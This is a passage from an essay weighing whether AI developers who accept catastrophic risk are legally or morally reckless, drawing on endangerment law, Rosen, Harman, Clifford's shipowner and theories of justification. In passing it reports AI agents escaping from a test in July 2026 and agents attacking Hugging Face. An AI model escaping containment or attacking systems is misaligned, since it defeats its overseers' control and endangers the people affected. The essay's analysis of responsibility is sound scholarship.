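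Even a good calculation may contain a mistake. In 1954 American physicists expected a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll to yield about 6 megatons. It yielded 15 because they had overlooked how one form of lithium would react. If a developer's argument that catastrophe is practically impossible has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, and there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is, then the risk is at least one in a million. Anyone would find it very hard to justify a figure like 10⁻³⁰ for a technology this new.

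### What experts' percentages mean

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a late 2025 survey of 272 experts on 24 risks from AI. The survey used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and can then change their answers. On average, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years if organizations and governments took no further precautions. For dangerous AI capabilities, the figure was 21.5%.

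The study defined catastrophe much more broadly than mass death, and it provides almost no information about extinction. An outcome counted as catastrophic if it caused more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or civilization-scale damage to something like democracy or privacy. If a life is valued at $10 million, a million deaths are equivalent to a loss of $10 trillion, which is 100 times the financial threshold. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds may not be equivalent and that experts may have had different kinds of harm in mind. The categories also overlap, so it would be a mistake to add up the percentages.

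The experts' estimates are more useful as evidence that precautions are worth taking but may not be enough. Even assuming practical safeguards were in place, the experts gave five of the 24 risks more than a 10% chance of catastrophe and all of them more than 5%. They thought that governments and developers of general-purpose AI had the most responsibility for reducing the risks, and that AI users and the general public were the most vulnerable.

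Saeri and colleagues describe their figures as summaries of expert belief, not calibrated frequencies. A weather forecaster who often predicts a 10% chance of rain can check whether it rained on about a tenth of those days. Nobody can check predictions of an AI catastrophe this way. When a developer puts the chance of one at 10%, she means roughly that she finds it as likely as drawing the one red ball from a bag of ten. That is enough to raise the question of recklessness, because we can ask whether she would be justified in drawing from the bag if the red ball meant that everyone died.

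The method works less well for very small chances. Few people could tell by introspection whether the chance of something unprecedented feels more like one in ten thousand or one in ten million, although the expected deaths would be 800,000 in the first case and 800 in the second. A developer who gives a very low figure therefore needs an argument for it that other people can examine. Her record on nearer-term questions would also help us judge the figure. If she had been equally sure that no AI agent would escape from a test in 2026, we should trust her other estimates less.

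### Reckless endangerment

Criminal law can punish people for endangering others even if nobody is hurt. Under section 211.2 of the Model Penal Code, a person commits reckless endangerment by recklessly doing something that puts, or may put, another person in danger of death or serious injury. The offence is a misdemeanour, which carries at most a year in prison under the Code. That penalty seems too light for risking 8 billion lives. New York also has a felony version, for people who show "depraved indifference to human life" and create a grave risk of death.

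A prosecutor who charged an AI developer would have to persuade a court that a catastrophe is a substantial risk even though nothing like it has ever happened. Courts are used to dangers that have killed people before. If fleeing robbers take an unwilling passenger on a high-speed car chase, a jury can easily see the danger, and it would be about as obvious in a van or a boat. It is much less clear which familiar danger losing control of an AI system resembles. The prosecutor might compare the developer to a builder who puts weak steel in a bridge, or to the owner of a dangerous animal who leaves the gate open.

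She might also point to deaths to which AI allegedly contributed. Florida's attorney general has opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI over the alleged use of ChatGPT to help plan a shooting that killed two people at Florida State University. But this concerns one user and a familiar kind of crime, so even a conviction would not show that training a more capable system endangers everybody.

Westen (2011), in *The Ontological Problem of Risk and Endangerment in Criminal Law*, identifies a general difficulty with endangerment offences. By the time of a trial, the danger has either caused harm or passed. If a man fires through the wall of a house and misses everyone inside, someone who knew the bullet's exact path could say it was never going to hit anybody. Westen argues that probability therefore cannot explain most laws against creating a risk that exists outside the defendant's mind.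 He would instead ask, roughly, whether harm would have followed if the facts had been somewhat different. A small change in the man's aim might have killed someone. It would have taken much larger changes for the agents that attacked Hugging Face to kill millions of people, so this test would probably not help a prosecutor much at present.

Judges have some reason to be wary of purely theoretical dangers. In 2008 two men sued in Hawaii to stop American involvement in the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva that they feared might destroy the Earth. They lost, and in 2010 a federal appeals court held that a speculative fear of future harm gave them no right to sue. If such fears were enough, anyone with an alarming theory could delay a laboratory's work for years. But the collider's own physicists had published detailed reasons for thinking it safe, whereas some leading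 AI developers say their technology might be catastrophic.

Legislatures can avoid the problem by specifying which conduct is too dangerous. In Germany, a drunk driver can be convicted without proof that anybody was in danger. A similar law could forbid companies to train or release certain AI systems without independent approval. A court would then only have to decide whether the company had approval, and the people who grant it would have to judge what chance of killing everyone is small enough.

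## Sincere belief that the benefits outweigh the risks

Developers who know about the danger and carry on usually say that the benefits outweigh the risks, and they often mean it. Their belief combines a forecast with a value judgment, so whether their sincerity is a defence depends on which they got wrong.

Suppose two developers each expect their systems to save 5 million lives, and each system has a 10% chance of killing everyone, which means 800 million expected deaths. The first developer thinks the chance is only 1 in 10,000, which would mean 800,000 expected deaths, so she goes ahead. The second knows the chance is 10% but goes ahead anyway, because he thinks each life he saves counts for more than 160 times as much as each life he endangers. Both sincerely believe that the benefits outweigh the risks, but she is mistaken about the probability of catastrophe, while he is mistaken about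 how much the lives he endangers count relative to those he saves.

Under Alexander and Ferzan's insufficient-concern rule, he is culpable and she is not, because the rule judges people by the probabilities they believe but not by how they value the outcomes. In a passage Simons quotes, they say that a person's belief that their lack of concern is justifiable "cannot make it so".

Some people's values would permit almost any risk. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, an online supplement to the AI critics Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, reports that Google's co-founder Larry Page fell out with Elon Musk over whether it would be acceptable for AI development to result in human extinction. The computer scientist Richard Sutton has asked whether it would be so bad if humans were not the final form of intelligent life. A developer who acted on such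 a view might be sincere and predict the consequences perfectly. If sincerity about values were a defence, he could knowingly let everyone die without being to blame. Simons points out that this defence would also acquit terrorists whose values are radically at odds with the community's.

It is often hard to tell whether someone has made a mistake about facts or about values. If a developer claims that life after AI will be twice as good, she is partly predicting people's health and leisure and partly judging what makes a life good. She can also hide how little weight she gives strangers' lives by raising her estimate of the chance of curing ageing from 50% to 99%. Her indifference then looks like an optimistic forecast, which Alexander and Ferzan would accept if she believed it.

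People also combine probabilities incorrectly. Simons imagines a driver who thinks that running a red light carries a 10% chance of hitting a pedestrian, and that a pedestrian she hits has a 20% chance of serious injury. The chance of seriously injuring someone is therefore 2%, but she might wrongly add the figures and get 30%. Alexander and Ferzan could reply that only her final figure matters, but she may never have worked one out. The same could easily be true of a developer who has separate hunches about whether a system will escape and whether anyone could then stop it.

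### The return of the reasonable person

If the developer's own scale of value doesn't count, someone else must supply one. Alexander and Ferzan leave this to the jury, which must decide whether the defendant grossly deviated from what an "ordinary, reasonable, law-abiding" person would do. Simons finds this surprising because Alexander and Ferzan refuse to use the reasonable person to decide what someone should have noticed.

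To show how arbitrary that would be, they imagine a man who drops a bowling ball from the top of a building to measure gravity, believing that there are people below. His companion thinks the danger is greater than he does, the doorman thinks it is slightly smaller, and a window washer can see that the street is nearly empty. In their view, there is no good reason to measure the risk by one of these people's beliefs rather than another's. But the companion, the doorman and the window washer could disagree just as much about how much danger an experiment is worth. If it is still not arbitrary to judge the man's values by a reasonable person's, Simons has a point when he asks why it should be arbitrary to judge his beliefs that way.

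Simons thinks the answer must lie in the distinction between fact and law. Alexander and Ferzan require people to understand what they are doing, but not to understand that it breaks society's rules. Simons doubts they are entitled to this distinction. If culpability requires a conscious choice to flout those rules, it seems that people should have to know they are flouting them. Bad values can also cause factual mistakes. The social ambition that might make Sam and Ruth rate a dinner party above their child's safety could also make them forget that the child is in the bath. Simons sees no reason to blame them in one case and excuse them in the other.

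He allows that using the reasonable person standard to limit punishment is less troubling than using it to extend punishment, and Alexander and Ferzan use the phrase "gross deviation" to spare people whose reasons almost justified the risk. But a jury needs a scale of value to judge how far someone's reasons fell short. Under their proposed jury instruction, jurors would weigh a person's reasons against the risk, with no guidance on how much any reason should count. They suggest that a criminal code could set the weights, but no existing code specifies how many cured cancers would justify a 1% chance of extinction.

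Simons also complains that talk of reasonableness blurs justification and excuse. Someone who says that a reasonable developer would have done the same may mean that the gamble was acceptable, or that most people could not have resisted the pressure to take it. Only the first is a reason to carry on, so a developer who knows that she is giving in to pressure cannot treat her future excuse as permission.

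### Whether a blameless moral mistake excuses

The philosopher Gideon Rosen thinks mistaken values can excuse people who are not to blame for having them. In *Responsibility and Moral Ignorance* (1999), he describes a Sumerian lord who keeps slaves in a society where nobody has ever objected to slavery on principle. It would have taken a moral genius to see that slavery was wrong. He also describes an American father in 1952 who saves to send his sons to college but not his daughters, because everyone he takes seriously believes this is how things should be. Both men act wrongly, but Rosen would not blame either of them.

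He says the same of President Truman's decision to bomb Hiroshima. If the decision was wrong, but Truman thought it right after reviewing the moral considerations on both sides as scrupulously as such a grave decision required, then he may have committed a monumental wrong without being to blame for it.

In *Culpability and Ignorance*, Rosen (2003) argues that people who act from ignorance are to blame only if they are to blame for the ignorance, whether it is factual or moral. Since people cannot simply choose their beliefs, he thinks they are to blame for ignorance only if they failed to do something about it, such as asking questions or stopping to think. If they did not realize they should have done this, they are to blame for the failure only if they are to blame for not realizing it. On his view, blame must therefore start with something they did while knowing they should not, and many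 wrongdoers may never have done such a thing.

Harman (2011), in *Does Moral Ignorance Exculpate?*, replies that having a false belief is different from being unsure. In her example, Alice spoons cyanide into Bob's coffee, thinking it equally likely to be sugar. She does not know that it is cyanide, but that hardly excuses her. Like Husak, Harman thinks that moral doubt need not excuse anyone either. If the worried developer wonders whether she has the right to take the risk, she cannot claim that it never seemed wrong to her.

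Harman also blames some people who have no such doubts. One example is a businessman whose brother calls his methods ruthless. The businessman discusses the criticism at length and concludes that the economy does better when companies maximize profits, even though some people get hurt. Harman thinks he is to blame both for what he does and for this belief. She suggests that we have a moral duty to believe the moral truths that bear on our actions, and that a false moral belief can itself be a way of caring too little about what matters.

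Her proposal extends Arpaly's theory of good will, which holds that what people care about matters more than what they think of their own conduct. Arpaly's best-known example is Huckleberry Finn, who helps Jim escape from slavery while sincerely believing that he is wronging Jim's owner. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018), Arpaly thinks that Huck deserves praise because he is responding to Jim's humanity. By the same reasoning, a developer's belief that she is doing right need not excuse what she does.

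The main objection to Arpaly and Harman is that it seems unfair to blame people who could not reasonably have been expected to do better. The philosopher William FitzPatrick tries to answer it with the example of Mr Potter, the ruthless businessman in the film *It's a Wonderful Life*. He thinks it is fair to blame Potter because Potter could have seen through his own excuses if he had been less arrogant, lazy or incurious. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Neil Levy objects that Potter does not regard these traits as faults, so he sees no reason to correct them. Harman thinks FitzPatrick makes ethics sound too easy, because a businessman could think hard about his critics' arguments and still reach the wrong view.

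For most AI developers, this dispute makes less difference than it seems. Frontier developers hear objections from their own staff, whereas the Sumerian lord had never heard an objection to slavery. Rosen would therefore excuse only a developer who had considered those objections about as carefully as his imagined Truman. Harman does not blame people for a false moral belief that comes from a blameless factual mistake. A developer who honestly and carefully put the risk at 1 in 10,000 would have a defence on either view.

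Rosen and Harman disagree about a developer who knows that the risk is 10%, studies every objection, and still gives other people's lives too little weight. Harman's view is more convincing if the developer values each life he endangers at less than a hundredth of each life he saves. It is hard to see how he could do that and still care about the people he endangers as he should. But Rosen's view seems fairer if the developer has misjudged a very difficult question, such as how much future generations matter. Someone can get that wrong while caring a great deal about everyone involved.

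### The shipowner who stopped worrying

In "The Ethics of Belief" (1877), the mathematician W. K. Clifford imagined a shipowner about to send an old ship full of emigrants to sea. The ship has often needed repairs, and people have suggested that it is not seaworthy. The owner wonders whether he should pay for a thorough overhaul, but reminds himself that the ship has survived many voyages and storms. He tells himself that Providence will protect so many families, and that it would be ungenerous to suspect the builders. By the time the ship sails, he sincerely believes that it is safe. It sinks in mid-ocean, and he collects the insurance.

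Clifford held the shipowner responsible for the deaths because he "had no right to believe on such evidence as was before him". Clifford thought the shipowner would have been just as guilty if the ship had arrived safely.

Alexander and Ferzan would have to say that the shipowner was innocent on the day the ship sailed, since he then saw no danger. They could still blame him for setting his doubts aside, if he realized that this would put the passengers at risk. But people rarely decide to deceive themselves. The shipowner may simply have enjoyed thinking about the voyages that went well. Harman, drawing on the philosopher Michele Moody-Adams, calls this motivated ignorance. People avoid information because they do not want to know it, and they may not realize that this is their reason.

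Rosen would object that people don't control what they believe. That may be true, but the shipowner could have sent someone to inspect the hull. He had a specific doubt and an obvious way to settle it, and many lives depended on the answer, so it seems fair to blame him for not settling it.

Wilful ignorance is easier to condemn, because the person suspects the truth when she acts. In *United States v. Jewell* (1976), a man drove a car from Mexico into the United States with 110 pounds of marijuana in a secret compartment. He knew about the compartment but said he did not know what was in it. An appeal court upheld his conviction for knowingly bringing in the drug, because someone who deliberately avoids confirming a strong suspicion can be as much to blame as someone who knows.

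In *Criminally Ignorant* (2019), Sarch defends this rule, which lets courts treat people as if they knew what they had avoided finding out, but only in some cases, because some people have much worse reasons than others for not looking. A developer who cancels a test for fear of the result has at least as bad a reason as the driver. Anthropic also gave up information when it halted its external hacking evaluations after the incidents of summer 2026, but the tests themselves had become dangerous.

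*Too Objective for Culpability?* (Sarch, 2023) describes the common view that culpability depends only on the reasons available to a person when she acted. On this view, if a developer leaves an alarming test report unopened, the reasons in it are still available to her, and she has responded badly to them. If no test could have revealed a flaw in her system, she may have done something terrible without being culpable.

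### Money and optimism

People can sincerely hold a belief that makes them rich, but their sincerity is then weaker evidence that the belief is true. Suppose careful people with nothing to gain would approve 80% of worthwhile projects and 20% of bad ones. If a project seems equally likely to be worthwhile or bad, approval from one of them should raise our confidence that it is worthwhile from 50% to 80%. Now suppose people with a large financial stake would approve 95% of worthwhile projects and 75% of bad ones. Approval from one of them should raise our confidence only to 56%, even if they are all honest.

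These percentages are invented, but the financial stakes are real for researchers as well as founders. Researchers at the leading companies earn six- or seven-figure salaries, according to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

Companies also have a reason not to work out the risk too precisely. In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer argue that an honest figure might frighten investors and make politicians question whether the companies should exist. They reviewed five developers' safety frameworks, dating from December 2023 to March 2025. In these, no developer gave any probabilities or said how much risk it would accept after taking precautions. They add that Anthropic had published no analysis showing that it removes more danger than it creates. Anthropic has since rewritten its framework.

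Collman and colleagues think honest figures would show that the companies are reckless, and they published their review with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has warned about superintelligence for many years. But it is fair to ask the companies for these figures, whatever they would show. NASA often publishes both its estimates of the chance of catastrophic failure and the level of risk at which it would consider stopping.

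Optimism also affects who becomes a developer. Some people already thought in 2015 that it might be very hard to make superintelligence safe, and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* notes that none of them founded OpenAI. Altman was warning about the danger that same year, so the founders were people who could take it seriously and still think that building the technology was a good idea.

The same thing can happen among employees. Suppose 70 of a company's 100 employees think the risk is worth taking. Each year, half of the doubters and a tenth of the others leave, and the company does not replace them. After two years, support for the company's course has risen from 70% to 88%, although nobody has changed their mind. Executives who are reassured by their colleagues' agreement may be overlooking the people who left. Agreement among critics can mislead for the same reason, because few people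 who think AI is safe join a campaign against it.

None of this makes an optimistic developer reckless. But a developer who knows that he might be biased without noticing has less excuse for relying on his own confidence. For the same reason, even an honest judge should not hear a case about a company in which she owns shares.

### Five developers and one mistake

Even if nobody had money at stake, a group of careful people could take a bad risk if each of them was able to take it alone. In a 2016 paper, Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this the unilateralist's curse. In one of their examples, scientists trying to develop an HIV vaccine accidentally create an airborne form of the virus. Most of them think publishing the discovery would be too dangerous, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference, and soon the details are widely known.

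Suppose a project is not worth the risk, but each of five developers independently has a 20% chance of wrongly judging that it is. The chance that at least one of them goes ahead is:

1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%

Suppose five developers independently judge whether a project's benefits outweigh its risks, and each is right four times out of five. If any of them can act alone, the chance that a project with greater risks than benefits goes ahead is about two in three. With ten developers, it is 89%. If the project needed the approval of three out of the five, the chance would be only 6%.

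Giving each developer a veto would create the opposite problem. If a project was worthwhile but each developer had a 20% chance of wrongly rejecting it, at least one of them would block it 67% of the time.

The developers' mistakes are unlikely to be independent, because they read the same research and hire each other's staff. If they always made the same mistakes, the chance of any of them going ahead would be only 20%. The true chance is probably between 20% and 67%.

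Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg think that people in this position should be less willing to act alone. They could share their evidence, give more weight to one another's judgment, or follow a rule such as majority vote. Several companies are already building frontier AI, so this advice comes too late to affect the decision to start. It still applies to later decisions, such as whether to be the first to release the weights of a dangerous model, or to use a training method that competitors have abandoned as unsafe. If four well-informed competitors have refused to do something, a fifth who thinks it worthwhile should find out why they refused before she does it. She may have seen something they missed, but she is at least as likely to be mistaken.

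### Reasonable disagreement about the weights

People can weigh the same risk differently without disregarding anyone. Suppose the worried developer thinks a year's delay would reduce the chance of extinction by half a percentage point. If AI would end all death and she counts only people now alive, the delay would have to reduce that chance by 0.75 points to make up for the people who would die in the meantime, so she can reasonably go ahead. Someone who cared mainly about humanity's survival could just as reasonably wait.

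They disagree only about what matters, since they agree on every fact. Philosophers have argued about future generations for decades without settling the question, so it would be unfair to accuse either of them of disregard for others just for being wrong about it. The same applies to disagreement about how much extra income is worth, which greatly affected Jones's results.

But reasonable disagreement has limits. If the developer believed a year's delay would reduce the risk by 3 percentage points, she would have to accept that it would prevent 240 million expected deaths. To refuse on the ground that waiting would lead to more deaths, she would have to think the delay itself added at least 2.25 points of new danger. She would need evidence for that, because it is a factual claim.

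She could also reach an unreasonable conclusion from assumptions that are each defensible. Suppose she counts only people now alive, expects AI to end ageing, assumes that her competitors are less careful, and doubts that more safety work would achieve much. If a third of well-informed people would accept each assumption, independently of the others, about 1 in 81 would accept all four. A developer who always chooses the assumption that lets her continue is not really weighing the considerations.

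A developer who weighs the benefits and risks reasonably may not be disregarding others, but that doesn't make it fair for her to impose the risk on them. If she knows that reasonable people disagree about how to weigh the two, she also knows that many of the people she endangers would reasonably have refused.

### How to tell a mistake from disregard

If a developer is honestly mistaken, her estimates of the risk should rise as well as fall. Suppose she puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% and plans a test with a 10% chance of finding a serious flaw. If finding the flaw would raise her estimate to 40%, a clean result should lower it to about 6.7%, because the average of the two, weighted by how likely each result is, must equal her original 10%. She cannot lower her estimate after every clean test and then explain away a bad one. A developer whose estimate fell with each uneventful release,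 but did not rise when agents escaped from a test in July 2026, was probably using evidence to reassure herself.

Values are harder to check, but one way is to imagine somebody else taking the risk. Suppose a foreign company had the same 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, and the world would get the same benefits if it succeeded. If the developer would call that company reckless, she does not accept the weighing of benefits against risks that she uses to defend herself. She can't justify the difference by saying she trusts her own engineers more, because the example assumes that the danger is the same.

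It also helps to see what a developer does when someone refutes her reasons. According to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, researchers now often say that if they do not build superintelligence, China will, but this was not the reason given when OpenAI began. The change could be innocent, because Chinese companies have become much stronger competitors since 2015. But if a developer gives a new reason every time an old one fails and never changes her plans, those reasons are probably not why she continues. If someone had shown Clifford's shipowner that his ship's past voyages proved nothing about its hull, he would probably have said he trusted in Providence and sent the ship to sea anyway.

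## Justification by the facts or by the agent's reasons

Suppose a developer goes ahead purely for money, but his project is worth its risk to the public. He has a good justification available, but it played no part in his decision. Lawyers disagree about whether such a justification counts, and their discussions usually begin with the case of a constable who shot a thief in 1850.

The constable, Dadson, was guarding a copse where people had been stealing wood. He saw a man named Waters come out with some, shouted at him to stop, and shot him in the leg when he ran. According to Smith (1989), in *Justification and Excuse in the Criminal Law*, the judges assumed that an officer could lawfully wound an escaping felon if there was no other way to arrest him. But stealing growing wood was a felony only if the thief had two previous convictions for it. Waters had enough convictions, but Dadson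 did not know that. A jury found Dadson guilty of unlawfully shooting Waters with intent to cause grievous bodily harm, and the judges who reviewed the case agreed.

### Deeds theories and reasons theories

On a deeds theory, an act is justified if the facts favour it, whatever the agent knew or wanted. Paul Robinson defended this view in 1975. The law allowed officers to wound escaping felons, and Dadson wounded one, so on this view he did nothing that the law was meant to prevent.

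A reasons theory also requires the agent to act because of the facts that favour the act. George Fletcher replied to Robinson along these lines in "The Right Deed for the Wrong Reason". The legal philosopher John Gardner later argued that an act is justified only if there is a good enough reason for it and the agent acts for that reason. Dadson had never heard of Waters's criminal record, so it could not have been his reason for shooting.

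Knowing a fact is also different from acting on it. Private Thain, a soldier in Northern Ireland, shot dead an unarmed man who was running away after assaulting a member of Thain's patrol. Thain claimed self-defence, but the judges did not believe him. His lawyer then argued that the shooting might have been justified as a way of arresting the man. The court rejected this because Thain had said that he decided to let the man escape rather than shoot to arrest him. American law is often more lenient about motive. Sarch gives the example of an executioner who commits no crime when he carries out a lawful death sentence because he wants to see the prisoner die horribly.

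The legal scholar Glanville Williams thought the judges were wrong about Dadson. If they were right, he argued, a British soldier who killed an enemy in battle, thinking he was killing his own drill sergeant, would be guilty of murder. Smith replies that the definition of murder does not cover killing an enemy in battle, so the soldier needs no justification, but Dadson did everything in the definition of his crime and needed a defence. In Smith's view, it was pure chance that Waters turned out to be a felon, and this made Dadson's conduct no better.

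Smith also points out that, oddly, the deeds theory justifies someone who shoots an attacker without realizing he is under attack, while it merely excuses someone who shoots because he reasonably but wrongly thinks he is. The theory thus gives the better defence to the person with the worse intentions, though this is consistent with making justification depend on external facts.

The two sides differ less in practice than it seems. Westen (2018), in *Unwitting Justification*, argues that both would punish people like Dadson for trying to do something they had no good reason to think lawful. The two sides disagree only about whether to convict them of the completed crime or of an attempt.

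### Which facts can justify a risk

When Dadson fired, Waters either had the necessary convictions or did not. The facts that favour taking a risk are harder to identify, because they could be the outcome, the objective chance of harm or the evidence available at the time.

Suppose a developer's new system saves 20 million lives and harms nobody. Before the launch, the best evidence indicated a 1 in 10,000 chance that it would kill everyone, or 800,000 expected deaths. Engineers later discover a hidden fault that meant the chance at launch was actually 2%, or 160 million expected deaths. The outcome and the evidence favour the launch, but the objective chance counts heavily against it.

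Objective chances are difficult to use. Alexander and Ferzan (2009) point out that to measure one, we must first choose a group of similar cases. A new AI model belongs both to the huge group of software products that never killed anyone and to the small group of systems that can break out of a test. Simons accepts that the problem is real but does not think it makes every objective measure arbitrary. AI raises a further difficulty. If a finished system already has or lacks the goals that would lead to catastrophe, someone who knew which was true might put the chance close to 100% or zero. We would then learn little more from the objective chance than from the outcome.

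Evidence is a more useful standard than the facts because people can consult it before they act, but whose evidence should count? A developer might believe that his system has a 10% chance of killing everyone, unaware that an independent laboratory has just finished an unpublished study showing that it is safe. If evidence held by anyone can justify his launch, he is like Dadson, with a justification he did not know about. It seems better to count only the evidence that a developer had or could reasonably have obtained, which would exclude the unpublished study.

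### When nothing goes wrong

When nothing goes wrong, people often infer that the risk was justified. The best argument for this inference starts with an imaginary adviser who knows the future. If launching an AI model was going to cure diseases and hurt nobody, she would have told the developer to go ahead, and in hindsight nobody would wish that he had ignored her.

Westen uses an example to show why outcomes seem to matter. Jack maliciously sets fire to Jane's cornfield, unaware that a forest fire is approaching. His fire creates a firebreak that saves the town. If firefighters had burned the field for that purpose, the town would have celebrated them. Westen thinks the town may punish Jack less than a successful arsonist because it is rightly relieved at the outcome. He takes this idea from Plato's *Laws*, in which a would-be murderer who fails deserves the same punishment as one who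 succeeds, but the community should be lenient because it has been spared a death.

This argument supports leniency toward Jack but doesn't show that his decision was justified. Westen himself considers Jack as culpable as a successful arsonist. The town also has more to be grateful for than most people who survive a gamble, because it needed a firebreak. An AI launch that hurts nobody may not have done any good, and any good it did may not have required the risk.

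No real developer can ask an adviser who knows the future. If a harmless outcome were enough to justify an act, a person who loaded one bullet into a six-chambered revolver, spun the cylinder and pulled the trigger at a stranger would be justified five times out of six, but he couldn't know beforehand whether he would be.

A good outcome is also weak evidence that the risk was small. Suppose we think it equally likely that a launch carried a 10% chance of catastrophe or a 0.1% chance. If nothing goes wrong, the probability that we faced the higher risk falls only from 50% to 47%. Extinction raises a further problem because people can look back only on gambles they survived, so the record would contain no extinctions however reckless developers had been.

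### Reasons the agent knew about

Alexander and Ferzan take a middle position in their model jury instruction, which Simons quotes. They tell jurors to consider the reasons that moved the defendant and "any other reason that might justify his conduct of which he is aware". They then tell jurors to weigh each reason by its force and by the probability the defendant assigned to the facts behind it.

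Under this instruction, Dadson has no defence, because he did not know about Waters's convictions. But a defendant who knows the justifying facts can use them as a defence even if he does not care about them. Sarch imagines that Darryl sees a trolley heading towards five people and diverts it onto a track where it will kill only one, Vicky. Darryl knows that this will save the five, but he does it solely because he hates Vicky and wants her dead. Alexander and Ferzan would not consider him culpable.

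That seems right if the question is what Darryl may do. If he had to leave the switch alone because he hates Vicky, four more people would die. It would also be strange to tell him that he may pull it only if he first changes his motive, since he probably cannot do that before the trolley arrives.

Sarch finds a tension in Alexander and Ferzan's position because they let motives affect the culpability of unjustified acts. In another of his examples, Mary and Barry each steal $5,000. Mary wants to send her struggling child to a better school, while Barry is bored and wants to go to Las Vegas. Alexander and Ferzan can say that Barry is more culpable. But Sarch wonders why Barry's boredom should affect his culpability if Darryl's hatred doesn't affect Darryl's.

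One reply is that a bad motive can make an offence worse only if there is an offence. This works reasonably well, but it means that a small difference in a project's known risks or benefits can determine whether motive matters. A developer's greed is irrelevant to culpability if the benefits slightly outweigh the risks, but can increase it if they fall slightly short.

Sarch's own explanation is that the law requires people to have something that stops them from committing crimes, whether conscience or fear of prison. Darryl would probably have lacked this if he had needed it, but he did not need it because diverting the trolley was justified.

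### Four developers

In a hypothetical case, four developers each take a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing everyone, which means 8 million expected deaths each. On the evidence, two of their projects can be expected to save 20 million people whom no safer project would save in time, and the other two only 2 million. In each pair, one developer wants money and the other wants to help the public. All four know the evidence and accept what it implies about the risks and benefits.

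The table is based on the assumptions that the available evidence supplies the justifying facts and that a project is worth its risk if the lives it saves outnumber the deaths it can be expected to cause.

| | Project is worth its risk (20 million lives saved) | Project is not worth its risk (2 million lives saved) |
|---|---|---|
| **Moved by profit** | Deeds theory: justified. Reasons theory: not justified. Jury instruction: justified, because he knows of the public benefit. | Deeds theory: not justified. Reasons theory: not justified. Jury instruction: not justified, and his motive may make him more culpable. |
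| **Moved by public benefit** | Deeds theory: justified. Reasons theory: justified. Jury instruction: justified. | Deeds theory: not justified. Reasons theory: not justified. Jury instruction: not justified, though her motive may make her less culpable. |

The theories disagree only about the developer who pursues a worthwhile project for profit. A reasons theorist can fairly say that he deserves no credit for the lives he saves. But if he ought to stop because he lacks a justification, he must give up a project that would save 12 million more people than it can be expected to kill. It makes more sense to say that he may go ahead but we should not admire him for it. We may still think badly of his attitude, or object that he is keeping an unfair share of the gains.

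A good motive does not justify a developer in pursuing a project that is not worth its risk. A reasons theory requires both a desire to help and facts that favour the project. If the developer had honestly expected the project to save 20 million people, jurors following Alexander and Ferzan's instruction would judge her by that estimate. The other two theories would at most excuse her, because the evidence did not favour the project.

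Whether justification depends on outcomes or on evidence can matter more than whether it depends on the deed or on the agent's reasons. The projects in the right-hand column would avoid catastrophe 999 times out of 1,000. If outcomes are what count, a deeds theorist would have to call these projects justified whenever they avoided catastrophe and also saved lives, even though they were bad gambles.

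### Mixed motives

Most founders presumably want both to do good and to make money. A reasons theorist then has to decide how much the public benefit must motivate them. Requiring it to be the only motive would condemn a surgeon who performs a necessary operation partly for her fee. It might be enough that a developer would stop if the public benefit disappeared but the profit remained.

Even that test can be hard to apply. Simons notes that there may be no fact about which of two intentions moved someone, a possibility Scanlon has defended. A developer may have told herself for years that what is good for the company is good for the world, and have no idea which she would choose if they conflicted.

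Jurors following Alexander and Ferzan's instruction need not determine which reason motivated the agent before deciding whether the risk was justified. They count every justifying reason she knew about. Developers still could not justify a large risk by adding a small good deed, because a small benefit can justify only a very small risk, as in the case of Frankie, who drove carefully to her victim's house. For example, a donation to a local school would do almost nothing to justify 8 million expected deaths.

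### Benefits discovered afterwards

A man has no right to arrest his neighbour for calling him a liar. Smith asks whether the arrest becomes lawful if the neighbour had, in fact, been shoplifting that morning. If it does, a bigamous marriage five years earlier would also make it lawful, which Smith considers preposterous. English law requires a person making an arrest to give a valid ground for it, and he cannot give one he has not thought of.

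The same applies to a developer who thinks of a benefit only after taking the risk. Under the jury instruction or a reasons theory, the benefit cannot justify what she did, because she did not know of it, so it was not among her reasons. On a deeds theory it might, if the facts behind it already favoured the project. Westen describes a mother who diverts a trolley to kill an enemy and then finds out, to her relief, that this saved her child. The rescue is a benefit, but it does not reflect well on her decision.

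A developer does not have to predict each specific cure, however. If she reasonably expected her system to make medical discoveries and it finds an unexpected treatment for malaria, that treatment is the kind of benefit she had in mind. Documents from before the launch would help show that she had this reason at the time and that her lawyers did not invent it later.

A new benefit can justify continuing a project even if it cannot justify having started it. Suppose a developer began a dangerous project purely to beat a rival, and two years later it shows promise against cancer. She can count the possible cure when she decides whether to take the next risk, but she cannot use it to justify the risks she took during those two years.

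### How much this matters to the charge

Frontier developers advertise the benefits of AI, so it would be hard to argue that they did not know about them. Under Alexander and Ferzan's instruction, proving that a developer was greedy would therefore not be enough to show that she was reckless. Critics would also have to show that the benefits she knew about did not justify the risk as she saw it.

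If they can show that, they do not need to prove greed, because the profit-seeker and the idealist would both lack a justification. Their motives would then mainly affect how much blame each deserves. Motive matters most to the charge if a project is worth its risk but the developer does not care about the people it helps. Reasons theorists could still deny that the risk was justified, but Robinson, Alexander and Ferzan could not cite the developer's indifference as a reason to call it unjustified.

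Some theorists also think that if an act is justified, other people may assist with it but may not resist it. Smith disagrees. He imagines an innocent man out shooting grouse who realizes that armed police have mistaken him for a dangerous criminal and are about to fire. Smith thinks the man should not be guilty of a crime for firing first if that is the only way to save himself, even if the police are also acting lawfully. People in danger need not give up all protection just because the person endangering them has a good defence. Similarly, if a developer was justified in starting a project when she had seen only her own tests, a regulator who has seen tests from several companies may still be right to stop it.

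## When awareness of the risk is spread across an organization

A regulator who compares several companies' tests may discover a danger that none of the companies has seen. A danger can also go unnoticed inside a single company if employees each know part of it but never share what they know. The three invented developers did not have this problem because each was one person.

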